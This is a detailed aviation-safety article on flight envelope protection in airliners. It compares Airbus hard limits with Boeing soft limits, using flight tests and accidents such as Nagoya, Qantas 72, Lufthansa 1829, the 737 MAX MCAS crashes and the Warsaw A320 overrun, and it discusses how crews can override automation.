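At 4.9 g the aircraft loses well under half as much height as it does at 2.5 g. Rogers derived the 4.9 g figure from an A320 near the end of a flight. The structure must withstand about 3.8 g at the maximum take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, and the same total force on a 130,000-pound aircraft produces 4.9 g. But he acknowledged that no engineering analysis supported this figure, and that the certification rules guarantee only 3.8 g at any weight. A pilot who pulled 4.9 g would risk damaging the structure, which makes sense only if the alternative is hitting the ground, because "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact", as Rogers put it.

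The F-16 shows that designers can be wrong about what conditions an aircraft may enter. Its flight computers had hard limits, and the manufacturer's calculations had not predicted a deep stall, in which the aircraft stays stalled in a stable condition. When pilots later encountered one in flight, the software did not allow them enough control movement to recover, so their last option was to eject. Designers later added a manual override of the flight computer. This supports Rogers's preferred remedy for airliners, keeping the hard limits and adding an override switch.

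False sensor readings can also make a limit act on a healthy aircraft, and then the case for an override is stronger still.

### Pulling without fear of stalling

Airline pilots get little practice near the edge of the flight envelope. Lauber, arguing for hard limits in Aviation Today, said a typical pilot might rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. Most airliners have no instrument showing load factor, so a pilot who suddenly needs 2.5 g in a conventional aircraft has to approach an unfamiliar limit by feel. Rogers agreed that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay or weaken a recovery. With hard limits, the pilot can pull the stick to its stop immediately. The pilot gives up some control authority, but the computers do the part of the task that most people cannot do well under pressure.

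The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, illustrates the benefit of a flight limit. The crew pulled up after a ground warning but left the speed brakes extended. According to the accident report, if they had held the best angle of attack perfectly, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it first hit. Holding that angle by hand is difficult because the speed and the stick forces keep changing. Rogers said a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference at Cali. An Airbus would also have retracted the speed brakes automatically, and Rogers recommended the same feature for the 777.

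Pilots can also break an aircraft with unnecessarily forceful control inputs. In November 2001, the vertical stabiliser of an American Airlines Airbus A300 broke off after the pilot made excessive rudder inputs, and the aircraft crashed. The A300 was an older design without fly-by-wire limits.

US Airways flight 1549 is the clearest example of hard limits helping in an emergency. In January 2009 the A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that in the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough to activate the angle-of-attack protection, which let the captain pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling. The NTSB also found that features of the protection kept the aircraft below the highest angle of attack that normal law could otherwise have allowed at that weight and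 configuration. It nevertheless concluded that the aircraft had provided the maximum performance available at the time. The protection limited the captain's control over the angle of attack, but he didn't have to divide his attention between the water and avoiding a stall.

Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed twice. Lauber objected that an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall", and that there were no data on which to base procedures or training. The stall objection applies mainly at lower speeds, where the wing is close to stalling before it reaches 2.5 g. At high speed the limit comes from the structure, and a button that released only the load-factor limit would leave the angle-of-attack protection working. The training objection is harder to answer, since pilots would need to practise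 a manoeuvre that few would ever fly.

Overrides of this kind exist for other functions. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, a pilot in an emergency can push the throttles through a gate to get more than 30,000 pounds of thrust from an engine normally limited to 25,000 or 28,000. The overspeed protection, which prevents the engine from destroying itself, keeps working.

Hard limits can also make pilots expect too much of the aircraft. The A320 had its first fatal accident after three months in service and another in 1990. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found nothing wrong with the equipment in either case, but found that the pilots did not fully understand what the aircraft would and would not do for them.

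### The union's flight tests

In the late 1990s, ALPA's evaluation committee tested both designs in flight, using the escape manoeuvre that crews fly when a warning system detects terrain ahead. Four committee pilots flew a 777-300 at Boeing's test centre in Seattle, and three of them then flew an A330-200 at Airbus's centre in Toulouse. None was rated on either type, though the three who flew the A330 had considerable experience on the similar A320. The pilots practised in engineering simulators beforehand.

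Each run began in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. In some runs the pilots aimed for a smooth pull-up at 3° per second to a nose-up attitude of about 17°, the industry's standard technique. In others they pulled back aggressively on the 777 or moved the stick fully back on the A330. They flew both techniques with gear and flaps down for landing, and again with both up. The table lists the runs for which the report presents detailed data.

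| Aircraft, configuration and speed | Pitch rate achieved | Load factor | Time below starting height | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 146 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 7.8 s | 82 ft |
| A330, landing, 145 knots | 6.0°/s (full back stick) | 1.44 g | 5.3 s | 52 ft |
| A330, gear and flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 5.7 s | 68 ft |
| A330, gear and flaps up, 250 knots | 5.5°/s (full back stick) | 1.83 g | 3.4 s | 40 ft |
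| 777, landing, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 5.7 s | 50 ft |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 4.8 s | 67 ft |
| 777, gear and flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 4.7 s | 80 ft |
| 777, gear and flaps up, 300 knots | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 3.1 s | 60 ft |

For the A330 in the landing configuration, the report's text gives smaller height losses than its table, 75 feet when flown gently and 35 feet with full back stick. The difference between the two techniques is similar in the text and the table. When the gently flown A330 had climbed back to its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet higher in the landing configuration and 172 feet higher with gear and flaps up.

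The aggressive pull did not always help on the 777. In the landing configuration, the aircraft lost 17 feet more with the aggressive pull than with the gentler one, though it spent less time below its starting height. During the aggressive pull, the pilot raised the nose to 30° and activated the stick shaker. The aircraft slowed to 105 knots at full thrust and stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet. The pilots also found it hard to stop at the intended attitude at higher load factors and often overshot by 2° or 3°.

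Rogers concluded that neither aircraft had a distinct advantage in open-loop performance, its response to a set input. In closed-loop flying, where pilots corrected continuously towards a target, the A330 gave more consistent results and reached the target faster. The A330 pilots needed no special training to use full back stick. Rogers also rated both aircraft easier to handle in the manoeuvre than conventional types.

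Even so, the team preferred the 777's soft limits. The report calls this a subjective judgement, based on the premise that a pilot might one day need the aircraft's full aerodynamic capability in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The tests could hardly have confirmed or refuted that premise, because no run exceeded 2.25 g, so the pilots never needed more load factor than an Airbus allows with its flaps up. The two aircraft also flew at different speeds and weights, and each line of the table is a single run, so small differences between the types mean little.

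The comparison within each type is more useful. According to Rogers, no US airline followed Airbus's full-back-stick procedure before the tests, because none thought it prudent. They used the gentle pull designed for conventional aircraft, so their pilots had the restrictions of hard limits without the main benefit. The tests led United Airlines to change its procedure.

In the end, Rogers recommended combining the two designs, so that the pilot could reach the maximum permitted performance as easily as in an Airbus and then override the limit if that was not enough.

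### Do accident records favour one design?

Airbus states that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of commercial aircraft with flight envelope protection, but it does not give the baseline, period or method. Aircraft without such protection are presumably older on average. Newer airliners have many other improvements, including better displays, navigation and engines, and the airlines that buy them may train their crews better. These differences could account for much of the fall.

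Suppose these other improvements alone would have cut the accident rate by 70%, to 30% of the original. The full 89% reduction leaves 11%, so the protections would have prevented about 63% of the remaining accidents. If the other improvements had cut the rate by 80%, the protections would have prevented 45% of the remainder. Both effects would still be large, but well below 89%. A fairer comparison would match aircraft of similar age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes, and count accidents per flight.

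Niedermeier and Lambregts, who worked for the German aerospace centre DLR and the FAA, cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. This evidence does not depend on Airbus's figure. None of the accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. If fly-by-wire aircraft had made 10% of the flights and had been as likely as the others to have a stall accident, the chance that none of the 27 accidents involved one would have been about 6%. At 20% of the flights, it would have been about 0.2%. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation unless their share of flights was small, but other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

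Soon after that count appeared, two fly-by-wire aircraft did stall and crash, both after sensor malfunctions had prevented the protection from working properly. Because these were modern aircraft flown by experienced airlines, the crashes make it more likely that the protections themselves had been preventing stalls.

None of this shows that hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus's page lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the types with envelope protection, so if its figure includes them, it covers both designs. The count of stall accidents also covers both. Fly-by-wire aircraft of either kind crash so rarely that any difference between the designs would be very hard to detect from accidents alone.

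Brennan and Li studied less serious events, using safety reports that crews submit to a NASA database. They selected 94 reports from Airbus crews and 94 from Boeing crews, of which 178 were usable. Automation problems were more common in the Airbus reports (61 against 45), and mechanical problems were more common in the Boeing reports (30 against 16). They found no evidence that either design philosophy adversely affected crews. However, they compared manufacturers, whose fleets include many older types without fly-by-wire limits. Reporting is also voluntary, so crews may not report problems they are used to. The study is therefore weak evidence that the choice between stopping and resisting the pilot makes no difference.

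Pilots' opinions are not a much better guide. Brennan and Li cite a 1995 survey by Tenney and colleagues in which Airbus pilots were the only group to favour hard limits. They also cite a study in which pilots tended to prefer the design they flew. Rogers's team is a partial exception, since most of its members flew Airbuses.

### Adding force to a sidestick

Airbus may have had little choice between hard and soft limits once it had chosen a sidestick. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which suggested that rising force does not work well as a soft limit on controls that move only a short distance. A large column has a long travel and a wide range of forces that designers can use to make the limit noticeable, while a sidestick moves only a few degrees under one hand. On the simulator stick that Van Baelen and colleagues used to imitate an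 Airbus, full deflection took only about 20 newtons (4.5 pounds). The FAA counts 25 pounds at the column as a significant override, which is more than five times as much. Designers therefore have difficulty making a stick stiff enough to warn a pilot without making it too stiff to use or too easy to push through by accident.

A standard Airbus stick is also passive. It contains springs, and the computers cannot change how it feels. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) explains that sticks with motors to change their feel were once too large, power-hungry and unstable, but that light and reliable ones now exist. Such a stick can let the pilot feel a limit while the computers still enforce it.

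Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested several versions. In early trials by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015), participants liked the added forces and recognised when the system was limiting their control, but did not consistently notice changes in the aircraft's condition.

In the 2019 experiment, 11 professional pilots with an average of about 4,100 hours on Airbuses flew an A320 model in a moving simulator with and without the feedback. The stick gave a single tick of 10 newtons as the aircraft left the safe part of the envelope, became stiffer closer to the limit, and shook near the minimum speed. If the pilot needed to push forward to recover, the stick's resting position moved forward. The pilots met a sudden change of wind on one approach and ice building up on the wings on another.

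The 11 pilots clearly preferred the feedback from the stiffening stick, but it did not significantly improve their performance or safety margins. This result covers both hard and soft limits, because the experiment also used alternate law, a backup control law in which the computers no longer cap the angle of attack. In that mode, the stick only resisted a pilot who was approaching a stall. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it had few pilots, and pilots naturally stay away from the limits and differ a lot in how they fly.

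Two later designs gave clearer results. One used asymmetric vibrations, which feel like a tug in one direction, to show the pilot which way to move the stick. Pilots did no better with it at first, but they learned the task faster. The other used force to guide the pilot away from the limits. It improved safety from the first use, but performance dropped as soon as the researchers removed the force. Van Baelen and colleagues recommend the vibrations for training and the guiding force for normal operation. Airlines following this advice would still have to prepare pilots to fly without the force, since a failure could remove it in flight.

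## What happens when automation resists or ignores the pilot?

The flight limits described so far work well when the computers receive correct data and the crew know what the automation is doing. In each event below, at least one of these conditions was not met, and in most cases the pilots had to work against the aircraft.

A pilot can regain control from automation that resists or ignores them by overpowering it, disconnecting it, or removing its input. Removing the input means isolating the sensor or computer that supplies the bad data by switching it off, which usually also disables other functions that use the same source.

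### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R, an older type with conventional control columns, was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around levers, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain told him to disengage the mode and descend. According to the FAA's case study of the accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the first officer pushed the column forward and also engaged the autopilot, which adopted the go-around mode and commanded a climb.

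The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also move the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of the elevator, which pilots normally adjust to trim the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the column. As the first officer pushed the elevator down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way, from 5.3° nose-up to its limit of about 12.3°. The two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out for about 30 seconds, so his push masked the change.

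In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) would have disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had excluded the landing and go-around modes, where pushing could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands but could not stop it trimming. The crew manual presented this override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but warned that using it could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

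The first officer tried the electric trim switch on his column, but it did nothing while the autopilot was on. The autopilot disconnect button and the hand-turned trim wheel between the seats would both have worked as overrides. The wheel also showed the stabiliser's position, but the cockpit was dark and the wheel was outside the pilots' forward view. The sound that normally accompanies electric trimming did not operate with the autopilot engaged.

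The autopilot disconnected at about 700 feet, leaving the stabiliser at its limit. By then the aircraft was so slow that a protective function called alpha floor added thrust, which raises the nose on an aircraft with engines under its wings. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward but could not hold the nose down. He tried to go around, and the extra thrust raised the nose to about 53°. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

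Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). It faulted the crew's coordination and understanding of the automation, but also the unclear manual, the lack of a direct warning and the activation of alpha floor, which pitched the nose up further and left less time to recover. The Commission doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews for such a situation, and asked Airbus to review the design with people's limited capacity under stress in mind.

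Airbus had already issued a modification in June 1993, after earlier incidents in which crews had pushed against the autopilot. It made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed it until the computers next needed repair. French and US regulators made it mandatory after the crash.

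One of those incidents suggests that the modification's effectiveness depends on the autopilot disengaging early. Near Moscow in 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 pushed against the autopilot during a go-around until it disengaged, by which time the stabiliser was already far nose-up. The aircraft pitched up to about 88°, slowed to 30 knots and stalled. It went through four cycles of steep climbs and dives before the crew recovered.

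### The US rule on overriding an autopilot

When regulators certified the A300-600R, the US rule on autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329, required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot quickly but did not address what should happen if they pushed against it instead. The FAA rewrote the rule in 2006, citing Nagoya among the events that had led it to re-examine its policy. Paragraph (l) now requires that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew push against it.

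The A300's go-around mode would have failed this test. An autopilot that stays engaged when the pilot applies force to the controls can still pass it, for example by not trimming against the pilot.

Paragraph (m) sets a similar requirement for automatic thrust. In a 1993 accident that the FAA also describes, the automation began a go-around while an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti, and the pilot held the throttles back by hand. One lever slipped from his hand during the landing, and its engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon.

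Another paragraph limits how far the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages. The system must not create hazardous loads or deviations after a malfunction, assuming the pilot starts to correct it within a reasonable time.

The rule covers flight guidance systems, meaning autopilots, automatic thrust and the displays that guide a pilot along a path. It doesn't cover automation that acts while a pilot is flying by hand, such as an Airbus flight limit. Another rule, 14 CFR 25.672, applies to stability augmentation and other automatic flight control systems. It requires that a pilot be able to initially counter certain failures without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by moving the controls normally.

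### Data spikes on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began to send brief, very inaccurate values. The autopilot disconnected, the crew received false warnings of both a stall and excessive speed, and two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped.

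*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces this to how the computers filtered angle-of-attack data. They compared the values from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. FlightGlobal explains that after this period they treated the next spike as valid. The filter therefore handled single spikes well but failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart.

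The false data made the aircraft appear close to a stall. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the angle-of-attack protection and a mechanism to counter pitch-up together commanded 10° of nose-down elevator, nearly the most the computers could command.

Captain Kevin Sullivan pulled his sidestick fully back, with no effect for almost two seconds. He then released it and made small inputs until the aircraft responded. He credited his US Navy pilot training for this and thought releasing the stick would not come naturally to most airline pilots. The aircraft pitched 8.4° nose-down and descended 650 feet. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The two pitch-downs injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Many had not been wearing seat belts.

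The autopilot was already off, and the crew had no direct way to disconnect the protection. Switching off the faulty air data unit would have removed the bad input, but the crew faced numerous warnings, most of them spurious, and nothing clearly led them to that unit. It marked its bad angle-of-attack values as valid, and Airbus wrote a procedure for this failure only afterwards. Sullivan suspected one of the flight computers and decided not to use it again. No crew could have found the right switch during the first pitch-down anyway, because the command lasted less than two seconds.

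Airbus later redesigned the filter, and Qantas replaced the air data units with another make. The ATSB found no other case of the fault affecting an aircraft's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. It classed the effect as "hazardous", for which regulators generally accept up to one event in 10 million flight hours, and judged that the design had met the requirement. But one event is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and at the usual 95% confidence level the record is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7 events per 10 million hours.

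### Frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829

One bad unit got past a filter on the A330. On Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same value, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct.

The frozen value was harmless at first. However, the angle of attack that triggers the protection falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number rose, the threshold dropped below the frozen value. The protection activated near 31,000 feet and lowered the nose. The frozen sensors could not detect that the angle had decreased, so the computers kept commanding nose-down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick.

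Pulling helped because the stick commands angle of attack directly while the protection is active. With the stick about half back, the commanded angle matched the frozen reading, and the aircraft flew level. If the Mach number had kept rising, the maximum permitted angle could also have fallen below the frozen reading, and then even full back stick would not have been enough to hold level flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned of this worst case in an emergency directive that December.

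The crew therefore held the stick back while they consulted the airline's engineers on the ground, and then switched off air data units. Without a reliable set of measurements, the computers reverted to alternate law, which has no hard angle-of-attack limit. The crew regained normal use of the stick and flew on to Munich without that protection.

Removing the input worked because the crew had partly overpowered the automation, which gave them time to work out the cause. EASA's directive made their improvised solution a procedure in which crews keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two. Regulators later required airlines to replace the sensor types more prone to freezing.

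### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, does not have fly-by-wire pitch control or hard limits like those of an Airbus. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At high angles of attack they generate lift, which makes the control column lighter to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. Certification rules do not allow this, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

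Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. Boeing removed the load-factor condition. It also raised the maximum movement to 2.5° per activation, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

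The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only the one on the side of the active flight control computer. Without the load-factor condition, a single false reading could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

Each MCAS activation moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so a full 2.5° movement took about nine seconds. Pressing the electric trim switches on the column stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. If the pilot only partly corrected each activation, the aircraft would get further out of trim each time. For example, if the pilot removed 2° of each 2.5°, the aircraft would be as far out of trim after five rounds as after one full uncorrected activation.

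On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop the trim motor by pulling the column against it, which triggered a feature called the column cutout. MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing made it bypass the cutout. This removed an override that pilots could trigger by instinct.

Pilots still had two cutout switches between the seats. On the previous 737 generation, one stopped automatic trim and the other stopped the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch stopped both, so pilots who disconnected MCAS also lost the motor that could quickly undo its trim changes and had to turn the trim wheel by hand.

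In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. US guidance allowed about four seconds for this. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also analysed the activation largely in isolation, although a false angle-of-attack reading could set off several other warnings at once.

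### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim. The captain countered it with the electric trim more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset MCAS. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

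Neither pilot used the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so they had no name for what was happening and no reason to connect it with the angle of attack. The stabilizer movements also stopped and started, unlike the continuous runaway crews trained for.

A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and completed their flight. The override was therefore usable, but to find it, the crew had to diagnose the problem correctly while several warnings were active.

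After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if this happened. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019. Soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75°, and MCAS trimmed nose-down. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew moved the switches to cutout.

By then the stabiliser was well out of trim and the engines were still at take-off thrust. As the speed rose, the air load on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the crew eventually switched the electric trim back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

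French and US investigators thought the Ethiopian final report included too little about the crew's failure to control speed and thrust. The manual trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But to use the wheel, the crew had to disconnect MCAS before it had moved the stabilizer far, and manage the thrust, all during a false stall warning.

### The redesign of MCAS

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second accident, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. A pilot can now always counter its stabiliser movement with the column alone.

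The changes address different override routes. Comparing the sensors removes the bad input without the crew having to find it, and limiting the stabiliser's movement lets the crew overpower the automation again. The FAA required simulator training and new procedures. EASA also allowed crews to isolate a falsely activated column shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, because the false warning was distracting them from flying.

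### The 2025 A320 pitch-down

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancun to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's factual account, republished on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers turn pilot and autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces.

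The JetBlue crew had nothing to override because the autopilot stayed on and restored the flight path itself. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes JetBlue's report, which attributed the fault to the second elevator aileron computer (ELAC).

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day, ordering airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The affected aircraft had a recent software version, L104, and most could be fixed by going back to the previous version. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, about 60% of those in service, and that about 1,000 of the affected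 aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft in the United States might need the work, at three hours of labour each.

Regulators acted because, in the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the structure, although the event that had occurred was minor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, kept the ban on the affected version but allowed airlines to install newer approved computers. It still describes the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Radiation, as proposed by Airbus, is the leading explanation of the JetBlue event, but the NTSB's factual account does not determine the cause and describes the investigation as ongoing.

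### Comparing the override routes

The table compares what each route offered the crews.

| Flight | Overpower | Disconnect | Remove the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140 | Pushing led the autopilot to trim further nose-up | Button available, but the autopilot came off too late | No false data to remove |
| Qantas 72 | Full back stick had no effect for almost two seconds | No control for the protection alone | Possible in principle, but no procedure for this failure |
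| Lufthansa 1829 | Stick about half back held the aircraft level | No control for the protection alone | Worked, after advice from the ground |
| Lion Air 610 | Electric trim worked while the captain kept using it | Cutout switches available but not used | No practical way in flight |
| Ethiopian 302 | Column force was not enough | Cutout switches used, but the trim wheel was then too hard to turn | No practical way in flight |
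| JetBlue 1230 | Not needed | Not needed | Airlines replaced the software afterwards |

How easily a pilot can recover depends heavily on which surface the automation moves. An elevator command ends when the computer stops sending it, so the A330 responded normally within seconds. A stabiliser stays where the automation leaves it, so at Nagoya and in both MAX accidents every second of delay left the pilot with more trim to undo, and disconnecting the automation did not undo any of it. A disconnect control for a function that moves the stabiliser is adequate only if the crew can also restore the trim quickly.

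Removing the input requires the most knowledge, because the crew have to trace the aircraft's behaviour to one of several sensors. The Lufthansa crew could do this because the aircraft was stable while they worked. On Qantas 72, the pitch-downs were too short for any route to help, and only a better filter could have prevented the injuries.

### Would soft limits have prevented these events?

On China Airlines 140, the first officer could push through the autopilot's resistance, but doing so made matters worse. He needed the autopilot to disconnect, or at least to stop trimming, so a soft limit would not have saved the flight.

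On Qantas 72, a soft limit like the Boeing 777's would probably have prevented most of the harm. The false angle of attack would have caused a heavy or shaking column instead of a large elevator command. But a sudden force can still move a column the pilot is holding lightly, and that force would have added one more false warning.

Lufthansa 1829 is the strongest case for soft limits. The pilots knew the aircraft was not stalling and had time to act. With a soft limit, they could have kept pulling back, even in the worst case EASA described, but they would have had to fly against a false resisting force until they found its source.

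The 737 MAX shows that leaving the pilot with final authority is not enough. MCAS placed no hard limit on what the pilot could command, and pilots could counter it with the trim or switch it off. In that sense it followed Boeing's philosophy of leaving final authority with the crew. But unlike the 777's added column force, MCAS repeatedly moved a powerful control surface by itself, and the aircraft lacked a limit on the automation's own authority.

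JetBlue 1230 probably has little bearing on the choice between hard and soft limits. If corrupted data in the ELAC moved the elevator, the fault lay in the computer that carries out commands, and a fly-by-wire aircraft with soft limits could suffer a similar fault. Pilots of such an aircraft could have pulled against the movement, but on JetBlue 1230 the autopilot corrected it within five seconds, and by then 22 people were already hurt.

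## What happens when landing logic refuses a braking or thrust command?

Automation can also cause trouble by refusing a pilot's command. Airliners use wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers to stop after landing. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' airflow forwards. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. All three devices can do harm at the wrong moment, so designers fit interlocks that keep them from working until sensors register a landing. Similar logic governs some thrust commands near the ground.

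### Why a reverser must stay shut in flight

On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing out of Bangkok when its left thrust reverser opened without a command from the crew. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. According to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, the redirected air severely disrupted the flow over the wing because the aircraft was flying fast at high power. The Seattle Times' *Lessons From Doomed Flight* (1991) explained that the left wing lost lift and dropped, while the right engine's forward thrust swung the nose round and worsened the roll.

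Certification rules required the aircraft to remain flyable with a reverser in any position. However, SKYbrary's *B763, en-route, North West Thailand, 1991* notes that recovery would have taken full aileron and rudder within four to six seconds, and pilots had no training for it. The official finding, quoted on the University of Bielefeld's *The Lauda Air B767 Accident*, was that the specific cause of the deployment "has not been positively identified".

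Nobody selected reverse on this aircraft, so an interlock against selecting it in flight would not have prevented the accident. But the accident showed how dangerous an open reverser could be, and regulators tightened the rules. Airbus then added a separate valve to the A320 family that blocks hydraulic pressure to each reverser, according to the Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024). The valve opens only if the other engine's thrust lever is not too far forward and the aircraft is either less than 6 feet above the ground or has its wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The engine's computer also requires both main landing gear legs to be carrying weight.

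An emergency override would have to bypass at least some of this logic. Any switch that lets a pilot open a reverser without a ground signal also creates a new way that a wiring fault or a mistaken selection could open one in the air.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because earlier arrivals had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The tower reported wind from the right, so the pilot landed with the right wing slightly low to counter it. By then the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

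The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres past its threshold. The computers did not register the left wheels touching down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the aircraft did not meet the conditions for using any of its braking devices.

| Device | What the A320's computers required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg of load on each main landing gear leg, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
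| Thrust reversers | Both main landing gear legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |
| Wheel brakes, alternate mode | None, once the crew had switched off the anti-skid system and nosewheel steering |

Every automatic condition had to be met on both sides of the aircraft. At that speed the wings were still producing a lot of lift, and the bank to the right kept weight off the left landing gear. The tyres were probably also skimming on water. The spoilers are meant to put weight on the wheels, but the computers were set to release them only after detecting that weight.

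| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Distance past threshold | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg registers contact |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot has the levers at full reverse |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg registers contact, and spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes start to work |
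| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full permitted power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

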